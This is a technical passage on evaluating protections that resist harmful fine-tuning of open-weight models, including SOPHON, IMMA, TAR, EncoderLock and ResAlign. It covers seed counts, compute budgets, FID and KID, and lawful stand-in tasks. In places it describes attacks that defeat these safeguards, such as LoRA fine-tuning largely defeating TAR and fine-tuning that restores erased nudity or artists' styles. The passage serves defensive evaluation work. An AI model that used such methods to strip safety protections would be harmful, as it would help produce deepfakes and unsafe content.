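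Using too few seeds can also reverse the ranking of two protections. Nguyen and colleagues compared representation noising with their own method, BECON, on a language model. With the first seed, representation noising looked much better after 20 epochs, with a harmfulness score of 15.7 against BECON's 27.5. With two more seeds, representation noising scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6. On average, BECON was better, at 25.6 against 32.3.

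For SOPHON's five seeds, Deng and colleagues report only the mean and the standard deviation. When the spread is large, these two numbers are enough to work out how well the best run must have done. For any set of scores with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{highest} \;\ge\; \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu - \text{lowest}}$$

At SOPHON's highest learning rate, the five protected runs averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. These figures imply that the best run reached at least 64%, even if the lowest run scored zero. This uses whichever of the two usual definitions of standard deviation gives the lower minimum. All five runs scored exactly 10% at epoch 15, and if the lowest was still there at epoch 20, the best reached at least 72%.

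Training from scratch at the same learning rate averaged 62.8% (standard deviation 0.4). At least one protected run therefore beat training from scratch within the original 20 epochs, even though the protected model's average was far lower.

A growing spread across seeds is also a sign that the test stopped too early. With Adagrad, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 points at epoch 10 to 12.7 at epoch 20, as some seeds began to recover and others didn't. With Adam, it rose to 10.8 at epoch 15 and fell to 4.0 by epoch 20, presumably because the slower seeds had caught up.

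### Reporting the best run and matching the budgets

An average over many attacks can hide the one that works. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported TAR's average result against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that for hazardous biology, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the protection, so the most effective attack made up one fourteenth of the average, even though a real adversary would use it every time.

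Hossain and colleagues report the worst case instead. For each combination of model and attack, they run 40 search trials and keep the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. At least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on each of the 21 models, including five with added protections.

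The mean is still worth reporting because it indicates how much luck or searching an adversary needs. An evaluator can publish the mean, the best run and the score of every seed in a small table.

Comparing the best of many runs is fair only if all three starting points get the same search, because extra attempts help most where results vary most. In SOPHON's test at the highest learning rate, the best of five seeds exceeds the average by at least 24 points for the protected model but by less than one point for training from scratch.

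However, the same number of attempts doesn't guarantee the same effort. The five protected runs took 100 epochs in total, which an adversary starting from random weights could have used for a single long run. Matching total compute, including failed attempts, lets the adversary divide it in the way that works best for each starting point.

The claim being tested also sets a minimum for that budget. If training from scratch takes 400 epochs, an evaluator who stops fine-tuning the protected model after 50 has shown only that adaptation failed with an eighth of the compute. To support the claim, the evaluator must use about 400 epochs' worth of compute on the protected model and still fail. This is practical for a small classifier, but few laboratories could afford to train a large text-to-image generator once, let alone spend as much again trying to fine-tune a protected one, so their tests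 can cover only a small part of the compute that the claim allows the adversary.

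## How is success judged when the model generates images?

An experimenter can score a classifier by counting its correct answers, but a request for a face has no single correct picture to compare a generator's output with. The generator might produce noise, a convincing picture of something else, the same face every time, or a copy of a training photograph. Not all of these failures matter to every adversary, since someone who wants one fake portrait doesn't need variety. Researchers use several scores, and a protection can look strong on one and weak on another.

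### The denoising loss

SOPHON's only score for image generation is the denoising loss. In Deng and colleagues' results, an unprotected model that has never trained on CelebA's faces has a loss of 0.477, about the same as the 0.479 of a network trained only on CelebA for 20 epochs. But the unprotected model learned from CIFAR-100, in which only five of the 100 classes are people, so it would mostly generate animals, plants and objects. The losses are probably close because removing noise depends heavily on features all photographs share, such as smooth areas and sharp edges.

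The protected model's starting loss of 0.990 is almost what a network would score by always predicting zero, if the loss is averaged over pixel values. The formula in the SOPHON paper sums the errors instead, which would give such a network a loss of about 3,072 on a 32-by-32-pixel color image. Deng and colleagues don't mention the normalization in their code's README, but 0.990 makes sense only as an average.

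A loss near 1 doesn't prove that the network has lost its knowledge of faces. If a network predicts noise with loss $L$ and no rescaling would improve its predictions, multiplying them all by a factor $s$ changes the loss to $1-(2s-s^2)(1-L)$. With $L = 0.477$ and $s = 0.01$, this is 0.990, so a network with the unprotected model's knowledge but outputs 1% as large would start with the same loss as the protected one. The protected network's slow recovery, rather than its starting loss, suggests that more than the scale has changed.

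The protected model was also still recovering at epoch 20. Its loss fell from 0.750 to 0.705 over the last five epochs, and at that rate it would reach the scratch run's 0.479 after about 25 more epochs.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows what a perfect loss would be. Many combinations of clean picture and noise could have produced the same noisy picture, and the best a network can do is predict the average of the possible noises. For a picture with $d$ pixel values, the remaining error is

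$$L_{\min} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t] \big\rVert^2$$

*Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this minimum depends on the pictures and the noise levels but not on the network. If the minimum is 0.44 for SOPHON's faces, the unprotected model's final loss of 0.445 is nearly perfect, and the scratch run's loss is about eight times as far above the minimum. If the minimum is 0.20, the scratch run's loss is only 14% farther above it than the unprotected model's. The paper also gives a way to estimate the minimum from the dataset, so an experimenter could report how far each model's loss is above it.

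Heavy noise is easy to predict and light noise is hard, so averaging the loss over noise levels also hides how well a model does at each one. The University of Cambridge course notes *Diffusion Part 2* therefore recommend plotting the loss separately for each noise level. A training run in those notes ended with a loss of 0.04, less than a tenth of SOPHON's. The pictures, the noise levels and the quality of the models could each explain the difference, so losses from different set-ups aren't comparable.

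A lower loss doesn't reliably mean better pictures, even within a single set-up. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on CelebA faces with seven optimizers. The final losses were within 1.8% of each other, but scores on a standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better, ranged from 6.3 to 15.3. The optimizer with the third-best loss had the worst score. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), which used plankton images, picture quality on the same measure kept improving after the loss on held-out images began to rise.

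The models in these comparisons all worked reasonably well. A difference as large as SOPHON's, 0.705 against 0.479, probably means the protected model generates worse faces. But the loss is too crude to show whether a protected model has caught up with one trained from scratch. Many modern generators compress images before adding noise, and the loss is even less useful for comparing two models that compress them differently. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) found only a moderate or weak correlation between loss and picture quality across such models.

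### Comparing sets of pictures

The quality score in those studies is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. The experimenter runs both sets through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keeps 2,048 numbers from near its last layer for each picture. These numbers are called features. The next step is to compute the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set's features, where the covariance matrix describes how the features vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

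$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if both sets have the same average and covariance. Unlike the denoising loss, it depends on finished images, and it penalizes a generator that makes the same face every time.

FID comes out too high when the experimenter generates too few pictures. An average over $N$ pictures differs randomly from the generator's true average, which raises the first term by $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_g)/N$ on average, even for a perfect generator. The second term also has an error. Generating the same number of pictures for every model doesn't make the bias equal, because $\Sigma_g$ differs between models. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed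 that one generator can get a better FID than another only because its bias is smaller.

Their remedy is to extrapolate FID to infinitely many pictures. *ArtFID* (2022), which applies the idea to imitations of artistic style, describes the steps: compute FID for several sample sizes from 5,000 upwards, plot the results against one divided by the sample size, fit a straight line, and read off the line's value at zero. This removes most of the bias but can't remove it all, because *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that nobody had established how many samples the extrapolation needs for a given accuracy.

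The bias matters when the protected model and the scratch run generate images of similar quality, which is also when it is hardest to tell whether fine-tuning takes as much work as training from scratch. If the protected model generates noise and the scratch run generates faces, the bias hardly affects the comparison.

Other choices can change the score as much as a real difference between models would. The generator in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) had an FID of 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against test images. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes how image-resizing software can also change the result greatly. All three runs therefore need the same reference images, sample size and code.

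FID is a poor fit for many restricted tasks because the adversary has so few pictures. Twenty photographs of one person can't determine a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. The kernel Inception distance, or KID, copes better with small samples. It uses a function $k$ that measures how similar two pictures' features are, and averages it over pairs of real pictures $x$, pairs of generated pictures $y$, and mixed pairs:

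$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

The estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the experimenter never pairs a picture with itself, although it will be noisy with 20 references. Newer versions use features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which cover far more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

None of these distances measures whether people find a picture convincing. In *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020), the model with arguably better pictures had the worse FID (28.9 against 26.9). A generator that memorized its training set would also score well on these distances, because its pictures would match the real ones almost perfectly.

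### Similarity to a reference picture or a prompt

For a particular artist or object, researchers usually compare generated pictures directly with a few reference pictures. The three scores that Zheng and Yeh used for the similarity gap ratio are typical.

CLIP converts pictures and text into vectors that point in similar directions when their content matches, so it can compare a generated picture with a reference picture or with the prompt. It is good at recognizing the subject of a picture but can miss details that identify one specific object. DINO, a network trained on pictures without labels, is usually better at telling similar objects apart, but it can't compare a picture with a prompt because it doesn't process text. LPIPS compares two pictures' activations in an image network position by position, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. It works well for two versions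 of the same picture but is less suited to measuring style, because two Van Gogh paintings with different layouts can have a large LPIPS distance.

A generator's images can become more similar to the reference images while the generator becomes less useful. Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned generators on 20 imitations of Van Gogh, then prompted them for a painting of a cat in his style. The generator whose Van Gogh style had been erased soon produced such paintings. With more fine-tuning, its images grew more similar to the training images but matched the prompt less well, a sign of overfitting. The generator protected with GIFT produced noise until about step 600, then near-copies of the training images with no cat. An adversary already has those images, so copying them achieves little. Evaluators can distinguish copying from learning a style by requesting a subject that isn't in the training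 images and scoring the match to the prompt separately.

### How IMMA works

The most detailed early test on a text-to-image model is Zheng and Yeh's evaluation of IMMA, which used all of these similarity scores, along with classifiers and human judges. They write its inner and outer loops as two nested problems:

$$\max_{\theta\in S}\; L(x_I, c;\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L(x_A, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

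Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $c$ is the unwanted concept, and $L$ is the denoising loss. The adversary trains $\phi$, which might be LoRA's added matrices or part of the model itself. The inner problem (on the right) uses a batch of pictures $x_A$, and the outer problem uses a separately drawn batch $x_I$. $S$ limits the outer changes to the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture.

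IMMA takes only one inner step per round, but each round starts where the last one stopped, so the simulated adversary keeps learning as the protection develops. If the adversary and the developer train some of the same weights, IMMA copies the adversary's version into the model before each outer step. When Zheng and Yeh removed either feature, fine-tuning could teach the model the blocked concept again. When they removed the inner problem and only maximized the loss, the model produced poor pictures even after fine-tuning for another concept. A full run of 1,000 steps against LoRA took six minutes on one GPU.

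### What the IMMA experiments found

One set of experiments tested whether LoRA fine-tuning could restore a concept that had already been erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were eight artists' styles, ten kinds of object, and nudity. For each style or object, Zheng and Yeh used 20 generated pictures to build the protection and 20 others for the fine-tuning, which lasted 20 epochs.

For the styles, IMMA reduced similarity to the references by an average of 23.8% on LPIPS, 5.9% on CLIP and 24.1% on DINO. These averages are calculated from the results for individual artists, because the averages in the paper's text are slightly lower than those results imply. The references were Stable Diffusion's own imitations from before the erasure, not real paintings. The scores therefore measure how closely the model returns to its earlier imitations, which may not resemble the artist's work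 well, especially for less famous artists.

For the objects, Zheng and Yeh also had a ResNet-50 classifier look for the object in 500 generated pictures. The table compares its verdicts with the similarity scores for five of the ten objects:

| Object | Fall in LPIPS similarity | Fall in CLIP similarity | Fall in DINO similarity | Recognized without IMMA | Recognized with IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
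| Parachute | 51.0% | 19.3% | 68.6% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| French horn | 6.9% | 8.1% | 30.3% | 80.2% | 0.4% |
| Church | 10.1% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 73.4% | 11.8% |
| Garbage truck | 7.5% | 5.2% | 20.0% | 40.8% | 7.6% |
| Cassette player | 11.7% | 3.7% | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

For French horns, LPIPS and CLIP similarity fell by only 7% to 8%, while the share of pictures in which the classifier detected a horn fell from 80.2% to almost zero. This may be because even unrelated pictures score well above zero on both measures. Part of the difference could also come from when the measurements were taken, because the classifier results seem to be from after three epochs of fine-tuning.

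After fine-tuning without IMMA, the classifier recognized the cassette player in only 2% of pictures. There was hardly anything for the protection to prevent, so the 0.2% with IMMA is no evidence that it works. Across all ten objects, the average recognition rate was 1.3% before fine-tuning, 45.5% after fine-tuning without IMMA and 2.2% with it. As a side effect, IMMA reduced how often the classifier recognized the other nine objects, from 70.6% of pictures to 49.3%.

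For nudity, Zheng and Yeh used an automatic detector, NudeNet, to count nudity in pictures generated from 251 prompts. After fine-tuning, the count was about 60% below ordinary Stable Diffusion's without IMMA and about 80% below it with IMMA. The protection therefore roughly halved the count, to about a fifth of ordinary Stable Diffusion's. The count included detections with a confidence as low as 0.05, so some may be false alarms.

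In the other set of experiments, Zheng and Yeh taught the ordinary model ten specific items, such as a chair and a purse, from four to six real photographs each. They tried three methods: DreamBooth, DreamBooth with LoRA, and Textual Inversion, which leaves the model unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent a new word. On average, IMMA reduced DINO similarity by 36.6% for Textual Inversion, 27.7% for DreamBooth with LoRA and only 12.0% for ordinary DreamBooth, which changes the most weights.

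DreamBooth also produced the negative ratios for the chair and for a lighthouse. The pictures in the paper's appendix suggest that it failed to learn either object even without IMMA. A negative ratio would normally mean that IMMA had helped the adversary, but it means little when DreamBooth fails both with and without IMMA. Checking that the unprotected model succeeds would have ruled out these two cases, as well as the cassette player.

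Finally, Zheng and Yeh showed 30 people four reference pictures and two generated ones, one made with IMMA and one without, and asked which was better and more similar to the references. All 30 chose the picture without IMMA every time. This is strong evidence that the protection has a visible effect. But a forced choice can't show whether the IMMA picture was good enough to use, because people would choose the better picture even if both were usable.

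All these experiments compare fine-tuning with and without IMMA, and none includes a model trained from scratch. For the objects, the missing result is fairly easy to guess. A text-to-image model trained from random weights on 20 pictures would produce almost nothing recognizable, except perhaps copies of those pictures. A protected model has to score close to zero to match it, which models protected with IMMA did for most of the objects but not for churches or garbage trucks. The result is harder to guess for styles, because nobody has measured how similar a failed picture is to the references.

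### Rules to set before the test

The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as success and how many pictures to judge. For example, success could mean that at least 30% of 500 new pictures, made from prompts the adversary didn't train on, show the concept and look convincing. With 500 pictures, chance alone moves this percentage by about four points in either direction. The experimenter can then record how much training each of the three models needs to reach that level.

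Applying such a rule takes two separate scores. A classifier or detector can decide whether the concept is present, but it may accept a smeared image of a parachute. Human judges can decide whether a picture is convincing, ideally seeing one picture at a time with real ones mixed in, to measure how often they misjudge real pictures. The result to report is the share of pictures that pass both tests, which can't be worked out from the two separate pass rates. If half the pictures are convincing and half show the concept, the share that does both could be anything from zero to half.

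A low share doesn't necessarily stop an adversary, who can generate many pictures and keep the best. If each picture succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At IMMA's average of 2.2%, there is about an 89% chance that the classifier accepts at least one of 100 pictures. The erased models scored 1.3% before any fine-tuning, so many of these successes would come from incomplete erasure or classifier errors. Generating 100 pictures takes little compute compared with training a model, but it should be included in the compute needed to get a usable picture.

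Papers usually print a few sample pictures. Readers can compare them fairly only if all three models used the same amount of compute, the same prompts and the same starting noise, and the experimenter chose the samples at random. SOPHON's denoised photographs don't meet this standard, because the model was given part of each face instead of having to generate all of it.

The scorer should also play no part in building the protection. If a developer trained a generator until ResNet-50 no longer recognized its parachutes, the generator might learn to add patterns that make ResNet-50 misclassify images in which people still see a parachute. IMMA largely avoids this problem, since it optimizes the denoising loss and Zheng and Yeh judged it with other networks and with people. The protected model and the scorers overlap slightly, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with a version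 of CLIP, and CLIP is also one of the scorers. The overlap is larger for SOPHON's generator, because its protection shrinks the predicted noise and its only numerical score is the error in that prediction.

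## Which restricted tasks and architectures make the test informative?

A protection can remove the advantage of pre-training only if that advantage exists. Before protecting the model, the experimenter should fine-tune it, train the same network from random weights, and check that fine-tuning clearly performs better or reaches the target level with less training. This check adds no extra runs, because a full comparison needs both anyway.

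Deng and colleagues published enough figures to apply the entry test to nine combinations of network and task. The table gives percent accuracy after 20 epochs.

| Network | Restricted task | Random weights | Unprotected | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer | STL | 46.3 | 71.7 | 25.4 |
| CAFormer | CINIC | 51.3 | 74.4 | 23.1 |
| CAFormer | CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 22.2 |
| CAFormer | SVHN | 84.8 | 93.2 | 8.4 |
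| CAFormer | MNIST | 98.4 | 99.0 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 61.5 | 70.9 | 9.4 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 71.5 | −0.6 |

SOPHON looks about equally successful in all nine rows, with protected models finishing between 8.8% and 19.6%, even though the unprotected weights gave an adversary little or no advantage in some of them. On MNIST, the advantage over training from scratch was only 0.6 points. With ResNet-18, training from scratch was ahead at every checkpoint, so an adversary had no reason to start from those weights for CIFAR-10 even before SOPHON made them a very poor starting point.

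A small advantage also makes the result noisy. Let $U$, $S$ and $P$ be the average scores of the unprotected, scratch and protected runs. The share of the advantage that the protection removes is $(U-P)/(U-S)$. If the protected model ends up near the scratch run, the standard error of this share over $n$ seeds is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_S^2)/n}}{U-S}$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations between seeds. With five seeds and standard deviations of half a point, the error is 1.4% of the advantage for CAFormer on CIFAR-10, 9% for ResNet-34, and more than 50% for an advantage as small as the one on MNIST.

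### When the advantage itself is misleading

A large advantage can come from a weak scratch run. On CIFAR-10, the unprotected CAFormer reached 84.9% and the unprotected VGG reached 84.6%, but CAFormer's advantage is nearly four times as large because it did much worse than VGG from random weights. Poor fine-tuning settings can also hide an advantage. A better learning rate might have lifted the unprotected ResNet-18 above the scratch run. The entry test's settings therefore need as much care as those of the main comparison.

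The amount of pre-training data matters too. Deng and colleagues describe training their classifiers on ImageNette, which has 12,894 training pictures, about half as many as the adversary's share of CIFAR-10. (The classifiers' 99.6% accuracy is surprisingly high for so few pictures, so they may have started from weights trained on more data.) They trained their image generator on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-100, while the adversary had 80,000 faces from CelebA. In practice, the developer usually has millions of pictures and the adversary has a few dozen. STL is the only one of the five classification tasks with fewer training pictures than ImageNette, and it shows the largest advantage.

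If a task fails the entry test, an experimenter can often make it usable by giving the adversary fewer examples, since pre-training helps most when data is scarce. The experimenter can also make the task harder, as Henderson and colleagues did when they replaced the gendered pronouns in their biographies with neutral ones. If neither works, the experimenter can still use the task to check that the code runs, but not to support a claim about how hard the model is to adapt.

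### When the advantage appears

On STL, the verdict of the entry test depends on when the experimenter looks:

| Starting point | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 15 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 23.5 | 38.9 | 42.8 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| Unprotected | 10.0 | 19.9 | 41.6 | 61.1 | 71.7 |

After 5 epochs, pre-training seems to hurt performance. After 10, the runs perform equally well, and after 20, the unprotected model leads by 25 points and is still improving quickly.

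The likely reason is that STL has only 5,000 training images. With batches of 200, an epoch takes 25 steps, or 13 if the adversary has half the images. Ten epochs would then be at most 250 steps, which Deng and colleagues give as the length of a single epoch on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 runs were also close together after 250 steps, at 49.1% from scratch and 52.4% for the unprotected model. On both datasets, the unprotected model's advantage seems to appear only after a few hundred steps.

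This also weakens the evidence that the protection works on STL. The protected model finished at 11.0%, but if an epoch was one pass through the images, it had at most 500 steps to recover. On CIFAR-10, recovery with Adam began only after 2,500 steps. Of the tasks in the table, STL best passes the entry test but probably got the shortest attack.

### Tasks that are too far apart

Harmful fine-tuning usually extends something the model already does well. For example, a generator that can paint in many styles learns another, or one that can draw people learns to draw a particular person. Many tests use original and restricted tasks that have much less in common, such as everyday objects and handwritten digits.

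*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents EncoderLock, a method for protecting an encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of features. The adversary can't change the encoder and trains only a new output network, called a head, on its features. EncoderLock looks for weights that matter for the restricted task but not for the original one, and changes them so that the features no longer separate the restricted classes. Meanwhile, it keeps training new heads on the restricted data, so that the protection has to work against heads that have adapted to it. EncoderLock has versions for labeled and unlabeled restricted pictures.

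The table gives a VGG-11 encoder's percent accuracy on the restricted task. All the datasets contain digits, which are handwritten in MNIST and USPS and photographed in SVHN.

| Original task | Restricted task | Unprotected | Protected, with labels | Protected, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | USPS | 96.4 | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 43.7 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Synthetic digits | SVHN | 90.4 | 41.4 | 75.3 |
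| SVHN | Synthetic digits | 97.0 | 15.7 | 94.0 |

Like non-transferable pruning, the version without labels barely protects against transfer between synthetic digits and house numbers (SVHN), which look alike. The labeled version works well in one direction but leaves 41.4% accuracy in the other. With MNIST as the original task, the protected encoder reaches only 19.0% on SVHN, but the unprotected encoder reached only 43.7%. SOPHON's network reached 84.8% on SVHN from random weights. It had more training data, but the gap is so wide that an adversary would probably do better to train from scratch than to use the MNIST encoder.

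Ding, Zhou and colleagues score a protection by its relative drop in accuracy, which hides how much accuracy the adversary keeps. The drop is 57% for the MNIST encoder and 54% for the synthetic-digit encoder, but the second leaves the adversary with more than twice the accuracy. They also propose a better standard, which counts an encoder as secure if the adversary does no better with it than by training from scratch.

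The same pattern appeared with larger sets of classes. When an encoder trained on MNIST was protected against CIFAR-100, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. When the restricted task was EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, accuracy fell only to 32.0%. Tests on distant tasks therefore make a protection look stronger than it is, both because pre-training helps the adversary less and because the protection is easier to build.

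SOPHON's generator has a related problem, because the restricted task was faces in general. A general-purpose generator that blocked all faces would be useless for most pictures of people. Someone making deepfakes needs one particular face, and the developer wants to block that face while leaving others alone. SOPHON's result on CelebA gives little evidence of whether such a narrow block is possible.

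### Near neighbours of the restricted task

A developer builds a protection from a sample of the restricted task, so the protection may fail to cover other examples of that task, or it may also affect similar permitted tasks. Testing for either problem requires datasets that the developer didn't use to build it.

One of EncoderLock's experiments tested for both, using a ResNet-18 encoder with ImageNette as the original task and identifying types of military vehicle as the restricted task. Ding, Zhou and colleagues built several versions of the protection from different kinds of pictures, then trained heads on real photographs of military vehicles.

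| Pictures used to build the protection | Military vehicles | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| None (unprotected) | 60.6 | 96.6 |
| Real, with labels | 11.5 | 94.2 |
| Real, without labels | 18.3 | 93.4 |
| Generated, from refined prompts | 23.7 | 92.9 |
| Generated, from first-draft prompts | 38.6 | – |
| Generated, from prompts written by people | 41.8 | – |

The generated pictures came from ten prompts written by GPT-4, which Stable Diffusion used to produce 1,000 images. In the refined version, a program measured how similar the images were, and GPT-4 rewrote prompts whose images overlapped. This made the pictures more varied and cut the adversary's accuracy from 38.6% to 23.7%. So the weaker versions failed to cover the whole task because their samples were too narrow.

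To see whether the protection spread, they tested the encoder on ordinary vehicles, weapons from a video game, and animals. Accuracy fell most on weapons and only slightly on ordinary vehicles, about as much as on animals. Heat maps of the encoder's attention suggest that this happened because the unprotected encoder recognized tanks largely by the gun barrel, and the protection moved its focus elsewhere. Someone who chose neighbouring tasks by name might have tested only cars and buses and concluded that the protection was precise. It is safer to test some tasks that share the restricted task's category and others that share its visual details. Separate tests are needed to show whether users can still fine-tune the model for those permitted tasks.

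### Why researchers use lawful stand-ins

For some of the worst uses, researchers can't test the restricted task itself. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, often with no general exception for research. Sexual deepfakes of real people would violate the privacy of everyone depicted, and a dataset for guessing people's sexual orientation would expose the people in it. Even where such a test is legal, few other laboratories could repeat it.

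The entry test makes this problem worse. It requires the unprotected model to succeed at the restricted task, so anyone who ran it on a harmful task would have to create the kind of model that the protection is supposed to prevent.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins, and each resembles the real problem in a different way:

- **Artists' styles** are close to a real complaint, because living artists object to imitation. They also suit the narrow kind of block that developers want. But a style is spread over a whole picture, so results may not carry over to a specific face.
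- **Objects** are easy to score, because an ordinary classifier can recognize a parachute. They are usually things the generator already knows, so a test measures how fast it recovers old knowledge.
- **Consenting people** are the closest lawful match for deepfakes. If their pictures weren't in the pre-training data, the generator has to learn something new, which it may do differently from recovering an erased concept.
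- **General unsafe-content benchmarks** use fixed prompts and automatic detectors, so the researchers can measure how often a model produces such pictures without publishing any.

Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on three kinds of concept: objects, styles and unsafe content. This is more informative than testing it on three artists' styles, because a protection that works on all three kinds is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. Success on a lawful stand-in task cannot prove that a protection would hold for the real material. Failure on one is stronger evidence, since there is rarely a reason to expect the same method to do better on a harmful task.

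Researchers don't always agree on whether a task should be restricted. Generating faces is the restricted task in SOPHON's experiments, while the study of ResAlign, another protection for generators, includes fine-tuning on photographs of real people's faces as a permitted use.

### ResAlign and the effect of varying the data

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, designed ResAlign to keep Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing sexual images even after fine-tuning. Their main concern is that users will undo this protection by accident. They found that fine-tuning an erased model on harmless pictures can bring back much of what the erasure removed.

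Like SOPHON, ResAlign simulates fine-tuning and changes the starting weights so that the fine-tuned model is safer. The simulations vary the pictures, learning rate, number of steps, loss and optimizer, and switch between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Building the protection takes about an hour on one GPU.

The next table shows the percentage of pictures that automatic detectors flagged when the model received prompts from a standard benchmark. Each fine-tuning run updated all the weights for 200 steps on one of two sets of harmless pictures. ESD and AdvUnlearn are earlier erasure methods.

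| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0 | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

The ranking of the two older methods depends on the dataset. AdvUnlearn looks better than ESD after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ but worse after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. ResAlign comes first on both, but its rate is almost four times as high on DiffusionDB, even though its simulations used images from that dataset. A test with only one dataset could have given the wrong ranking or a misleadingly low rate.

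Varying the data in simulated fine-tuning also produced most of the improvement in protection. Without simulated fine-tuning, 22.7% of pictures were flagged after training on DreamBench++. Adding simulations lowered this to 18.3%, varying their data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying their settings as well lowered it to 1.9%. Li, Gu and colleagues made these changes in a fixed order, so varying the settings might have contributed more if they had done it earlier.

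They also tried four other fine-tuning methods: LoRA, DreamBooth, SVDiff and CustomDiffusion. The simulations had not included the last two. The rate stayed at or below 0.5% each time, compared with 32% to 36% for ordinary Stable Diffusion after the same fine-tuning. However, they used a different dataset for each method, such as Pokémon drawings for LoRA and pictures of a dog for DreamBooth, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Running two of the methods on the same two datasets would also have taken four runs and would have separated these effects.

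Almost all of these runs involve users who mean no harm, so they don't show what happens when someone tries to undo the protection. The closest test mixed unsafe pictures into the fine-tuning data. When these made up a fifth or more of the data, most of the older methods approached the unprotected model's rate. ResAlign's rate stayed much lower but rose with the share of unsafe pictures. Li, Gu and colleagues consider perfect resistance to harmful data inherently difficult, if not impossible, because an adversary can treat the blocked content as a new task and pre-trained generators learn new tasks easily. That ease of learning is the pre-training advantage, and their experiments can't show how much of it ResAlign removes because they don't include a model trained from scratch.

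### Whether results carry over to other networks

EncoderLock's results changed with the architecture even when the tasks stayed the same. With synthetic digits as the original task and MNIST-M, a colored version of MNIST, as the restricted one, accuracy on the restricted task was 40.9% with the protected VGG-11 encoder and 10.0% with the protected ResNet-18. Without protection, the two encoders were only three percentage points apart.

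The ranking of EncoderLock's versions on military vehicles changed with the architecture. The labeled version was the strongest for ResNet-18, but the version without labels was the strongest for a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them together. On the transformer, the adversary reached 18.2% accuracy against the version without labels, 21.6% against the labeled version, and 29.3% against the version built from generated pictures.

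That transformer is closer to a model worth protecting than most of the networks in these tests. Facebook trained it on ImageNet for 2.6 days on 16 GPUs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours, and then released it.

EncoderLock's threat model is narrower than SOPHON's. It assumes that the attacker trains a new head on a frozen encoder, which is realistic when a company keeps its weights private and sends users only the features. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune all of them, so resistance to new heads is weak evidence that an openly released encoder would resist fine-tuning.

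Trying many heads doesn't necessarily make the test stronger either. Ding, Zhou and colleagues tried 16 designs, with one to four layers and up to 136 million weights, on an MNIST encoder protected against USPS. Twelve scored 17.89%, two scored 13.15%, one scored 9.87% and one scored 8.47%. These are the shares of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 6 in the USPS test set, so each head was almost certainly predicting a single digit for every picture. The results don't show whether the encoder had lost all information about the digits or its features were in a form that none of the heads could start learning from.

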